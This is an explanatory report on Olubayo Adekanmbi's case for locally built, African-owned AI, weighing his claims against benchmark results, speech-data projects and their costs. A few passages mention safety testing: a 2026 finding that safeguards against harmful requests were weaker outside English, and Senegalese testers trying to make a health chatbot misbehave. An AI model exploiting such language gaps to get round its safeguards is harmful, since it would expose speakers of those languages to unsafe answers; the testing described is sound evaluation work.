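# Olubayo Adekanmbi on culturally grounded AI, local data and African data sovereignty

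## Who Adekanmbi is and what the argument says

Olubayo (Bayo) Adekanmbi is a data scientist and former telecommunications executive in Lagos, Nigeria. In 2016 he founded Data Science Nigeria (DSN), a non-profit that teaches artificial intelligence and builds AI tools. In February 2025 he and Ife Adebara, a researcher in computational linguistics, launched EqualyzAI, a company that makes language models for African users. Adekanmbi argues that AI systems trained mostly on Western data misread African users, and that Africans should therefore collect the data, build the models and own both. He has made this case mainly in interviews and on panels. His fullest statement of it is a few minutes of remarks in Lagos in June 2025.

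### Career and roles

Adekanmbi came to AI through marketing data. In 2001, according to TechCabal's October 2019 interview *My Life In Tech*, he joined 1-2-1, a Nigerian company then gathering data on smokers for British American Tobacco. In 2009 he joined the mobile operator MTN in South Africa as head of analytics and strategy, and in October 2016 he became chief transformation officer of MTN Nigeria. He later led the sustainability programme at Airtel Africa, a rival operator. At the two companies, according to Nuwer's (2024) *Nature* feature *Why AI might be a game-changer for Africa*, he used AI to study the behaviour of 200 million mobile users in 20 countries and designed ways to make them consume more. He told Nuwer that he had begun to wonder what else such data could be used for.

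Adekanmbi had the idea for DSN in 2015, during a study break from MTN. He told Afolabi, in the interview *I ventured into Artificial Intelligence to help shape the future of Nigeria* (about 2022), that he had watched university researchers in Britain move their work straight into companies and knew of nothing similar at home. DSN began in December 2016 as a series of free bootcamps, which he largely paid for himself. It had reached more than 850,000 learners by about September 2025, according to TechCabal's *The former MTN and Airtel executive who wants to democratise AI*.

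The same profile reports that Nigeria's communications ministry acknowledged the DSN team's contribution to drafting the country's National AI Strategy in 2024. GSMA's *AI for Africa* (2024), a study by the mobile operators' global trade body, lists Adekanmbi in its expert advisory group. Sessionize's *Olubayo Adekanmbi*, a biography in a directory where speakers supply their own details, also lists Meta and the UK AI Safety Institute among the organisations he has worked with on AI governance and safety.

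The British role probably refers to the international review of AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Part of the review's secretariat is at the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) lists Adekanmbi as a senior adviser. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January 2025, dates his contribution to before he took up the post at EqualyzAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) no longer lists him.

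### How a model learns a language

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. During training, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process for the next word, billions of times.

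The model learns from regularities in its training data, which is the text, speech or images it is trained on. Nobody gives it a grammar or a dictionary. In Yoruba, for example, *ọkọ* means husband, *ọkọ́* means hoe and *ọkọ̀* means vehicle. Only the tone differs, and people often leave out the tone marks when they type. A model can still tell the words apart by the words around them, but only if its training data includes each one in enough sentences. When there is little text, the model's guesses are corrected too few times during training and stay poor.

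Researchers call a language in this position low-resource, meaning that little of its speech and writing exists in a form a computer can read. Such a language can still have many speakers. Hausa and Yoruba together have more than 100 million, according to Adekanmbi's speaker biography. In an account of African speech-data projects, Nanyang Technological University (2025) traced the shortage partly to colonial rule, under which many peoples' languages were pushed aside.

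At EqualyzAI's launch on International Mother Language Day in February 2025, Adekanmbi told reporters that the company makes AI learn a language "the same way a child learns a language", according to BusinessDay. The comparison overstates how efficiently models learn. A child learns from a tiny fraction of the language that an LLM is trained on, and if models learned like children, the scarcity of African text would matter much less. However, models do carry over some of what they learn in one language to another, so a shortage of text weakens a model without always making it unusable.

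### The argument, step by step

Adekanmbi set out his full argument on 4 June 2025 in Lagos, at Goalkeepers, a Gates Foundation event on progress towards the United Nations' development goals. Channels TV's *AI Must Be Localised To Work For Africa* reported his remarks at length. Put in order, they are as follows.

1. AI serves people only if it understands them, because it turns their knowledge into instructions that others can use on everyday problems. By knowledge Adekanmbi means language and culture, and also a people's values and ways of knowing.
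2. AI works by recognising patterns. If the training data is biased or unrepresentative, the answers will be wrong.
3. Most African languages exist in no digital form (Adekanmbi's figure is more than 95%), so a model has nothing to learn from.
4. The most advanced models therefore fail on African languages and in African contexts, more than 90% of them by his estimate.
5. So Africans must collect the data, build the models and shape the products themselves.

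The first step of the argument describes an LLM as storing a people's knowledge as instructions, which is inaccurate and better suits older rule-based programs. This matters little, because the next step replaces that description with pattern recognition, which is accurate. Adekanmbi's example is predicting disease, apparently in plants (the transcript has "types of plans"). The system needs many kinds of example to learn what the disease looks like, and it can answer a new case only as well as those examples allow. The example also shows that the argument applies beyond language, since a detector trained on the wrong leaves will fail even if its English is perfect.

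Data can also take forms other than text. In the same remarks, Adekanmbi described how movement records from telecoms networks had revealed how communities cluster in places without conventional population data. He concluded that people should look for what they already have and can put to new use.

The last step of the argument does not follow directly from the one before it. If models fail for lack of African data, then somebody should gather it, but that alone does not show that Africans must do the gathering, still less that they must build the models. Adekanmbi supports this step with a Nigerian proverb that you cannot shave a man's head in his absence. He added the example of a woman who wants a gorgeous hairstyle. Even the finest logistics will not help her unless she is in the room, and she must also be the centre of attention.

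The proverb is partly about accuracy, because a barber has to see the head. It is also about participation, because the man in the chair can say how he wants his hair cut, object, or leave. Participation would matter even if the data were perfect, since a foreign laboratory might obtain a flawless archive of Hausa speech and still build something that no Hausa speaker had asked for.

Yet in the proverb the man only has to be present, and somebody else may hold the razor. An American company that hired Yoruba speakers, paid them and let them test and reject its designs would satisfy the proverb, but not Adekanmbi's conclusion that the models must be "built by the people". He needs another reason for that conclusion, and the one he later gave concerns power.

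### Three different claims

Adekanmbi makes an empirical claim that leading models fail African users, a technical claim that data from local speakers would fix the failure, and a political claim that Africans should own the data and the models. He presents the three as a single idea, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for all.

Even if today's models do fail, local data might be a poor remedy. The available datasets might be too small to change much, or the problem might be one that no dataset can fix, such as a clinic with no internet connection. General progress in AI might also close the gap before the data is collected. In any of these cases, the empirical claim would be true, but the technical claim would be false or irrelevant.

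If local data worked very well, a company in California could buy recordings in Lagos, train its model on them and sell the service back to Nigerians, who would get good answers from a system in which they owned nothing. The empirical and technical claims would both be right, but neither would be a reason for African ownership, because local data would have fixed the model without it.

The political claim can also hold without the empirical one. If foreign models mastered every Nigerian language, a hospital could still refuse to send patient records abroad, and the people whose voices are in the training data could still want a share of the income. Results from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, can therefore seriously weaken the empirical claim without weakening the case for ownership.

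Adekanmbi's practice separates the technical claim from the demand that Africans build and own the result more than his rhetoric does. Techeconomy's *How Adekanmbi, Opeyemi Leverage Meta's Llama Technology to Drive Social Good Initiatives* (2024) reported on his projects that use Llama, a model that the American company Meta trained. At Goalkeepers he told young developers, as good news, that the Gates Foundation was already developing the speech data for many Nigerian languages. Relying on foreign models and money is consistent with the technical claim but harder to reconcile with the demand for African ownership.

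Adekanmbi is not alone in combining technical and political concerns. *Power Asymmetries, Bias, and AI, a Reflection of Society on Low-Resourced Languages* (2026), a paper from the African natural language processing workshop in Rabat, treats language as both. Its remedies include community-led data collection and evaluation that takes context into account. A person can reasonably hold both views, provided each has its own support.

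### From talent to data to ownership

In its first years, Data Science Nigeria (DSN) focused on training people. Its *Annual Report July 2018* (2019) carries the slogan of one million AI talents in ten years and a vision of making Nigeria one of the world's top ten AI talent destinations. In the year the report covers, DSN ran a machine learning competition for 10,212 students from different campuses and sent volunteer tutors to 30 cities. It also gave away drives holding more than 10,000 teaching videos, for learners with poor internet access.

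The videos came from leading universities and conferences around the world. At a workshop in Abuja in 2018, Adekanmbi urged the audience to read current machine learning papers and find local uses for them. Applying knowledge from anywhere to Nigerian problems differs considerably from the later insistence that AI itself must be developed from African material.

Adekanmbi was talking about local data before EqualyzAI existed. In the October 2019 interview he spoke of "AI-powered discrimination" and said that Nigerians could not wait for others to complain of having no Nigerian data, and that "somebody's got to collect it". DSN had already built an application to collect it. The Star's *A local voice for financial wisdom is close at hand* (2023) reported that by October 2023 he was presenting a tool that let people who cannot read or write, especially women, track their income and spending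 by talking to their phones. Such a tool depends on someone having recorded speech in local languages. In September 2024 he told Nuwer that Africa had both the talent and the raw datasets.

Language became central to Adekanmbi's argument at the launch in February 2025. How many of our languages, he asked, are on the internet for AI to learn from? He warned that without a larger presence online, Africans faced "a form of neo-colonialism" in which dominant languages would dictate the future of AI. He also said that several Nigerian languages had died out because nobody had digitised them. That claim is doubtful, because languages die when children stop learning them from their parents, and for most of history they survived without digital records. But a lack of recordings does make a dying language much harder to revive.

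Adekanmbi emphasized ownership more in the autumn of 2025. "Ownership is power", he said in TechCabal's *The next decade of Africa's tech evolution*, where he compared AI with Nigeria's export of crude oil and import of refined products. In the September profile, he had said that sovereign AI becomes possible once the talent and infrastructure exist. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and govern with its own talent, data and computing infrastructure.

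The newer themes build on the older one and have not replaced it. Techeconomy's *Data Science Nigeria Concludes 8th AI Bootcamp* (30 October 2025) still gives the mission as one million talents in ten years. *Forbes Africa* profiled Adekanmbi in 2026, and the summary of that profile in Data Science Nigeria's *Mentions and Media* emphasises AI that people can speak to in more than 75 African languages.

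### The commercial interest

EqualyzAI sells the kind of products Adekanmbi recommends. Oluka (2025), in *EqualyzAI Launches as a Groundbreaking AI Language Startup in Africa*, listed the products shown at the launch. DataCollect gathers what the company calls hyperlocal data from native speakers in a particular community, dialect and field of use. AfroSLM is a small language model for financial education in Yoruba and Hausa that can run without vast computing power. The third, uLearn, drafts lesson plans for teachers. TechCabal's profile describes the company as a for-profit spin-off of DSN and mentions banks and telecoms operators as possible users of voice products built on its recordings.

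EqualyzAI uses the alleged failure of foreign models to sell its own. In April 2025, *EqualyzAI pledges to democratise AI for Africa* (Chinedu, 2025) relayed a statement in which the company contrasted the major AI platforms, which it said struggle with non-Western languages, with its own models, which it called the world's first to be built from the ground up on African linguistic patterns. The call for ownership is also tied to a product, UpGPT, which works much like ChatGPT but runs offline or on a customer's own machines. TechCabal presents it as DSN's answer for companies that fear sending sensitive data abroad.

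Adekanmbi's commercial interest does not make his argument wrong. He was asking for Nigerian data more than five years before EqualyzAI opened, which is evidence against the idea that he invented the problem to sell a solution, although DSN was already consulting for multinationals in 2019. His interest does limit what his word alone can establish. He heads a company that competes with the best models, so his claim that their failure rate is above 90% needs support from people who do not compete with them.

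## Do leading AI models fail African users?

Adekanmbi bases his argument on two figures. He says that more than 90% of the most advanced AI models fail on African languages and contexts, and that more than 95% of African languages are not digitised. The Channels TV report of his Goalkeepers remarks gives no source for either figure. Adekanmbi also did not define "fail" or "digitised", and whether he is right depends largely on what those words mean.

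### What "95% not digitised" could mean

On the strictest reading, a language is digitised if a computer can read any of its text, and by that standard the figure is far too high. *Toucan* (2024), a study of machine translation, lists a language model called Cheetah that covers 517 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. Its developers needed some digital text in each, so no more than three quarters of African languages can have none. Adebara, Adekanmbi's partner at EqualyzAI, was Cheetah's lead developer.

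In a looser sense, a language is digitised only when useful software works in it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) sets out a five-level scale. Languages at the first level have no digital support, those at the second have some digital content, those at the third have tools such as a spell checker or machine translation, those at the fourth have some speech processing, and those at the fifth also have virtual assistants. A language with an online Bible and little else would be at the second level, with far too little content for a chatbot.

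The looser reading has some published support. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 models and found that they supported 42 African languages, leaving more than 98% unsupported. However, the review relied on what developers publish, and the makers of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 do not clearly document which languages those models handle. Adekanmbi's figure may also come from a forecast. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) cites a 2013 estimate by the linguist András Kornai that only 5% of the world's languages were likely to achieve substantial digital use. Nothing connects Adekanmbi to that estimate, which was not specific to Africa.

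These figures count languages, not speakers, so a language with 500 speakers counts as much as Swahili. The 42 include Amharic, Somali, Swahili and Yoruba, so the share of Africans who speak no supported language is much lower than 98%. Text is still scarce even in the large languages. GSMA's *Beyond the Digital Divide* puts African languages at less than 1% of web content.

### What "90% of models fail" could mean

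A model might fail by scoring below some pass mark, or by doing worse in African languages than in English. Scores in *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) show how much the choice between these definitions matters. Professional translators put the benchmark's English test questions into 17 African languages. Its three tasks are school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

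The researchers tested 16 LLMs. Six were proprietary: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus. The other ten, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Aya, were open models, which anyone can download. GPT-4o had the highest average score in African languages, at 59.0%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro at 58.3%. No open model reached 40%.

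All 16 models fail if the pass mark is 60%, but at least two pass if it is 50%, so the failure rate is then at most 88% and Adekanmbi's figure is slightly too high. If failing means doing worse than in English, all 16 fail, but by that standard a model that scored 95% in English and 90% in Hausa would fail too.

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023, later updated with models from 2024) is broader, covering 64 African languages, 15 tasks and 22 datasets. It tests GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and ten open models, including versions of Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Aya-101. GPT-4o scored more than 25 points higher in English than in a sample of 14 African languages. For Gemma 2 27B, the best open model, the difference was more than 40 points.

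The results support Adekanmbi's explanation as well as his complaint. In IrokoBench, the lowest scores were in languages such as Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, each with less than 50 million characters of web text available. But newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the scores only show how models performed in 2024.

### Three kinds of failure

Both benchmarks mostly use questions that have little to do with Africa, so they measure how well a model works in a language. A model that handles the language well can still lack local facts, or have the facts but apply the wrong society's norms. Weaknesses in language, local facts and norms need different remedies.

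Start Magazine's *If you don't speak English, it's better not to ask the AI*, which relays an *Economist* article of March 2026, gives the example of a woman late in pregnancy who asks a leading model about her swollen legs. In English, the model might warn her about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. In Swahili, the same model is more likely to tell her not to worry, even though it has the relevant information. Chair (2026) responded to the *Economist* article in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, arguing that such drops in accuracy can be a matter of safety.

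When a model lacks a fact, it gets the answer wrong in every language, so translating the question or improving the model's Swahili does not help.

The third failure, which is harder to recognise, is making wrong assumptions about people's circumstances. Brittle Paper's *African Languages Are Being Left Behind by AI* (2026) reports that researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini how many seasons there are. Both answered four, although West Africa has mainly two, wet and dry. The question, as reported, did not mention West Africa, and either system could probably have described the rainy season if asked. The mistake was to assume that the user lived in a temperate country. Such assumptions can do more damage when money is involved. An article from the Global Center on AI Governance gives the hypothetical example of a Kenyan farmer whose family holds its land without a formal title, as is common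 there. A credit-scoring system that relies heavily on title deeds rates him a high risk, even though he has repaid his earlier loans.

### Missing language or missing knowledge?

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate the first two failures. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the country's fertility rate. Each question exists in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The researchers also adapted every question to the United Kingdom and the United States, giving 1,500 items per model.

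The design varies one thing at a time. If a model answers a question about Britain correctly in English but not in Yoruba, the language is the problem. If it answers correctly in English about Britain but not about Nigeria, it lacks the Nigerian fact. The researchers tested eight models: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3, Mistral Large 3, and two small models adapted to African languages, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across all eight.

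| Questions about | In English | In Nigerian Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| The UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| The US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

In English, models score about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about Britain or America. Switching the Nigerian questions from English to Yoruba lowers scores by only 9 points. The strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on British and American statistics in English, but only 28% or 29% on Nigerian ones. The highest score on the Nigerian questions in any language was 31%, by GPT-5.6 in Igbo. N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1 scored 15% and 11% in English, though they are far smaller than the leading models.

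This is bad for Nigerian users, but it only partly fits Adekanmbi's explanation that models fail because African languages are not digitised. The Nigerian statistics are already digital, public and in English, so more Yoruba text would not supply the missing numbers. Afolabi and colleagues think that models learn the statistics poorly because they sit in tables inside PDF reports, while training data is mostly ordinary prose. They expect that letting a model look up the official tables would work better than further training.

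The benchmark is also narrow. Nigeria's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey supplied the answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions, so the low scores largely measure how well models recall a single report. Claude Opus 5 graded the answers, including its own, and no human checked the grades. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a broader set of English questions about all 54 African countries, it answered 96% correctly on culture and 98% on politics, but only 26% on statistics.

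Researchers at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, found the opposite balance with another benchmark, Afri-MCQA, and blame language more than missing knowledge. The benchmark has roughly 8,000 questions in 16 languages about images from 13 African countries, such as a beaded Setswana garment or a Ugandan snack brand. MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026) reports that most current models cannot understand African cultures in African languages. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to subject matter. They say the web describes everyday culture well, so models have knowledge of it that they can lose when the language changes. That seems right, and it means that no single ratio of language failures to knowledge failures holds for African users in general.

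### Will general models close the gap?

Africa may not need its own models if general ones keep improving. On IrokoBench, OpenAI's general model GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 30.2% in African languages, and its later general model GPT-4o averaged 59.0%. The gap with English shrank from about 42 points to 28 or less. As models grow, they seem to transfer more of what they learn in English to languages with little text.

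Akera, Ouma and colleagues, who built models for Uganda's languages, acknowledge in *Sunflower* (2025) that leading LLMs perform strongly in the most common African languages, such as Swahili and Yoruba.

The newest evidence, from the British and American questions in NaijaFacts, is stronger still. These questions test whether a model can still give facts it already has when a Nigerian asks for them in a Nigerian language. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the average score in the four Nigerian languages was between 6 points below and 3 points above the score in English. The best models have almost eliminated the language failure for short factual questions in these languages.

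Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3, by contrast, lost 28 to 32 points on the same questions, about two thirds of their English scores. This matters because developers can download both models and run them on their own machines, as a Nigerian hospital or bank might want to do. Customers cannot download the proprietary models that scored best.

Progress may also not reach the smaller languages. Akera and colleagues point out that developers start with the languages that have the most speakers, which leaves patchy coverage in a country as diverse as Uganda. English scored near the top on every task in SAHARA, a benchmark of 517 African languages, according to Tech Policy Press' *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*. Wolof, Oromo, Kinyarwanda and even Hausa were consistently among the lowest. A general model is unlikely to learn a language well if almost nobody has written in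 it online, whoever builds the model.

Better scores do not guarantee safer answers either. Tech Policy Press's *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* cites a 2026 test in which safeguards against harmful requests held in English but were much weaker in other languages.

Adekanmbi's 90% figure was therefore fair for models in 2024, if failing meant doing clearly worse than in English. It is probably still right for hundreds of smaller languages, but it is too sweeping for the best models of 2026 in Nigeria's largest languages. This progress does not prove that local data is unnecessary, because African recordings and texts may have contributed to it, and the leading companies do not disclose their training data.

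### Testing a model on the people who will use it

An overall score can hide a failure that affects only some users. Suppose a developer tests a health chatbot on 1,000 questions. Of these, 950 come from a group that the training data represents well, and the chatbot answers 96% of them correctly. The other 50 come from a poorly represented group, and the chatbot answers only half of them correctly.

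- Well-represented group: 96% of 950 = 912 correct answers
- Poorly represented group: 50% of 50 = 25 correct answers
- Overall: 937 correct answers out of 1,000, or 93.7%

The developer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 94%, although the chatbot is wrong half the time for the second group. If the chatbot launches in a region where half the users belong to that group, its accuracy there will be 73%. A separate score for each group would reveal the problem, but the test would need more than 50 questions from the second group, because with only 50 the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

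Contextual evaluation means testing a model on the languages, facts, norms and tasks of the people who will use it, which takes more than translating an existing English test. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report on a safety test that government bodies from several countries, including Kenya, ran in ten languages, one of them Kiswahili. They concluded that testers must adapt their prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

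In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a test for the filters that check whether a chatbot's answers are safe. They started with questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written for a Google project. One question is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in that country. Other models wrote conversations in which the chatbot followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate was used to translate everything into ten African languages.

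The researchers then asked 15 models to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. They scored each model by F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a model misses violations or raises false alarms. DeepSeek-3.1 had the highest score in the African languages, 80.6, compared with its 98.4 in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model with 120 billion parameters, scored 95.1 in English and 52.0 in the African languages.

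UbuntuGuard's results mainly show a language failure, although its name and purpose suggest a test of social norms. The English version has the same African rules and situations, and several models scored above 98 on it, so good models can apply the norms once somebody writes them down in English. The test does not show whether a model would know the norms without the written rules. Translation errors may also explain part of the drop, since native speakers checked only four of the ten languages, with one speaker and 20 samples for each.

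YUX (2025), a pan-African design company, studies norms more directly by asking people about them. For its AfriStereo dataset, it surveyed 107 people in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria and collected 1,164 stereotypes about groups such as women, traders and the Igbo. It turned each stereotype into a pair of sentences, such as "men are strong" and "men are weak", and compared the probabilities that a model assigned to them. GPT-2 Large assigned the stereotype a higher probability 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased model should do so about half the time. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the result provides little evidence about leading models. YUX also acknowledges that many of the stereotypes it collected, especially those about gender, are not specific to Africa.

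YUX also tests finished products for problems that a conventional benchmark would mostly miss. In Senegal, 15 people aged 18 to 27 tried out a reproductive-health chatbot, attempted to make it misbehave and suggested improvements. They wanted a less robotic voice and, if possible, local languages. YUX also tested a Wolof speech recogniser on clean recordings and on 120 samples of speech from the community, covering different regions and accents. The recogniser got 23% of words wrong on the clean recordings and 31% on the community samples. The company's checklist for African products includes whether a system can cope with people who mix languages and whether it runs on a cheap phone with a poor connection.

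GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, released in July 2026, adds a large reusable set of safety tests across African languages and contexts.

### EqualyzAI's demonstrations

EqualyzAI has offered its own evidence that foreign systems fall short. At an event it held in Lagos in February 2025, the company compared two of its products with Google Translate and ChatGPT, according to TechCabal's *International mother language day*. Staff showed Google Translate losing the context of a conversation about money, while AfroSLM, EqualyzAI's small language model for finance, produced a relevant translation. Honey, its WhatsApp chatbot that gives advice on pregnancy and reproductive health, reportedly understood local slang and cultural nuance better than ChatGPT did.

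These comparisons show that a foreign system can fail on a particular example, but not how often it fails. The company chose the examples and presented them at its own event. TechCabal does not report a test set, scores, the number of attempts or which version of ChatGPT the company used. Google Translate is a general-purpose translation service, so its failures are weak evidence for a claim about the most sophisticated AI models.

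A convincing test would not be difficult to run. EqualyzAI could ask Yoruba and Hausa speakers outside the company to write several hundred questions about money or pregnancy, and keep those questions out of its training data. It could put them to its own products and to the best current models, and have other speakers rate the answers without knowing which system produced them. Nurses would also need to check Honey's medical advice, because it can be dangerous even when the street slang is perfect.

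Adekanmbi has not set out such a method in his reported statements. When people at the event asked how EqualyzAI would ensure that its language data was accurate and free of discrimination, he described a two-stage review by expert linguists. That is a sensible check on a model's training data, but it does not measure the model's answers.

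## Can locally collected data repair the failure?

Recordings of local speakers have clearly improved speech recognition in several African languages. The evidence that local data helps is weaker for chatbots and other text systems. Small African language models do well on some narrow tasks, but they do much worse than the best general models on knowledge and reasoning.

### From speaker to product

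Data Science Nigeria (DSN) has worked on crowdsourced data since at least October 2019. The Gates Foundation's grant record, *Data Science Nigeria* (2019), lists $1.35 million to test whether crowdsourcing data was a feasible, reliable and cost-effective way to improve health services. EqualyzAI now gathers language data through its own platform, DataCollect. According to TechCabal, the work runs roughly as follows.

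1. EqualyzAI recruits native speakers in their communities and rewards them for contributing.
2. The speakers record themselves in their own dialects, translate sentences, produce conversations that mix languages, and label images.
3. Speakers also check the accuracy of translations.
4. Expert linguists review the data in two rounds.
5. Engineers train a small model on the data, such as AfroSLM, the company's model for finance.
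6. The company puts a model into a product, such as the pregnancy chatbot Honey, or sells datasets and access to its models.

Adekanmbi told TechCabal that a related platform, EqualyzCrowd, pays ordinary people so that AI can learn "all the variations in our language and style". It has collected more than 900 hours of Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English from over 10,000 contributors, mostly about health, finance and farming. The recordings cover many speakers but include only about five minutes of audio from each on average.

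A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, so somebody has to transcribe every recording unless the speaker was reading from a prepared text.

In *5 Minutes with Oluwaseun Nifemi*, the EqualyzAI senior data scientist calls crowdsourcing promising but slow and resource-intensive. She says the work needs native speakers who are also trained linguists, because they can catch subtle shifts of tone and idiom.

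### African Next Voices

The largest test of this approach so far is African Next Voices, a project that DSN leads with Maseno University in Kenya and the University of Pretoria in South Africa. Its teams recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, according to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*.

Three researchers on the project, including Adekanmbi's partner Ife Adebara, described it in The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025). DSN took charge of Bambara, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba. The other teams covered five languages in Kenya and seven in South Africa, bringing the total to 17, one fewer than in the press reports. Some contributors read sentences aloud and others spoke freely about daily life, health, money or farming. The researchers say every contributor gave informed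 consent and received fair pay.

Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) reported in September that the recordings were open for developers to use, but the teams have released them in stages. *Swivuriso* (2025) describes 3,000 hours from the South African team, and the Kenyan team produced more than 3,000, according to Data Science Africa's *DSA Visiting Fellowship 2025 2026*.

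The Bambara recordings show how much work it takes to turn recorded speech into usable training data. RobotsMali, a laboratory in Bamako, made them and described the process in *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2025). Trained facilitators collected 612 hours of spontaneous speech from 512 people. Removing silences and inaudible passages left 423 hours. Human transcribers corrected the text for 159 of those, about a quarter of the hours collected, and the rest have only machine transcripts. The laboratory released all of the data, along with its models and its recording app.

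Google's African speech collection has an even larger gap. *Introducing WAXAL* announced more than 11,000 hours of speech in 21 languages, of which about 1,250 hours have transcripts for speech recognition.

### The cost of covering every language

African Next Voices gives a rough idea of what it would cost to record all of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages on the same scale.

- 9,000 hours ÷ 18 languages = 500 hours per language
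- 500 hours × 2,000 languages = 1 million hours
- $2.2 million ÷ 9,000 hours = about $244 per hour
- 1 million hours × $244 = about $244 million

Governments and large donors could afford that. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) notes that a group of development funders had recently announced more than $100 million for AI.

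However, the estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the $2.2 million paid for all the recordings, and Meta also gave money. Maseno University's *The African Next Voices Workshop* describes the Kenyan work as a one-year pilot with Gates funding, so the $2.2 million may have covered only part of the project.

Transcription could cost far more in other languages. For the cost analysis, Diarra and colleagues followed ten people who spent 25 working days correcting machine transcripts of Bambara. Each hour of audio took 36 hours of work at home, where power cuts were common, and about 30 in a supervised office. Professional transcribers of English typically need three to six hours per hour of audio. All nine transcribers who answered a survey had university degrees, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years, because Malian schools teach in French.

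If each hour of audio takes 36 hours to transcribe, a million hours would occupy 18,000 people full-time for a year. Even if speakers received nothing, $244 per hour of audio would pay transcribers less than $7 an hour. Better software reduces the work. After RobotsMali retrained its recogniser on the first 98 hours of corrected speech, its team needed about half as long per hour of audio. But many languages have almost nobody who can write them, and some have no writing system. For these languages, a trained linguist may need 30 minutes to two hours to transcribe one minute of speech.

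The average of 500 hours also makes little sense for the smallest languages. In a language with 500 speakers, everyone, including children, would have to record an hour. But related languages may be able to share data. Speakers of Bambara, Malinke, Dioula and Mandinka can understand one another, so one good dataset might help about 40 million people.

Finally, the estimate covers only data. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a separate grant of almost $5 million for African language models and tools, more than twice the recording grant. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Masakhane's language hub chose 26 further projects from more than 800 applications for grants of up to $250,000. According to Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026), the projects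 cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real examples, is much cheaper. Adekanmbi's team generated synthetic images of African fashion, *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022. The method suits clothing because a generator trained on some photographs of a garment can vary the pose, colour and lighting, which also vary in the real images where a model must recognise the garment.

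For speech data, an LLM can write sentences in Hausa and a speech synthesiser can read them aloud, so every recording comes with a transcript. In their cost analysis, Diarra and colleagues cite an estimate that good synthetic speech in Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa costs less than 1% as much as human recordings. They also warn that models trained heavily on synthetic speech perform poorly on real people's speech, which is much less regular.

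A generator can recombine what it learned in training, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody recorded. Suppose farmers in one district have their own word for a cassava disease, and no text or recording contains it. The LLM will not write the word except by accident, so the synthesiser will not produce it. A recogniser could train on a million generated sentences and still miss the word when a farmer phones for advice. Somebody has to ask the farmers first, and then a generator could produce thousands of sentences containing the word.

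People who know the language need to check synthetic data too. The *Proceedings of the 7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing* (Chimoto, Lignos and colleagues, 2026) include an experiment in which LLMs wrote Swahili sentences and labelled the feeling each expressed. A native speaker checked a sample and agreed with 81% of the labels.

### Measured gains in speech recognition

Researchers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate. They count the words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and divide by the number of words the person said.

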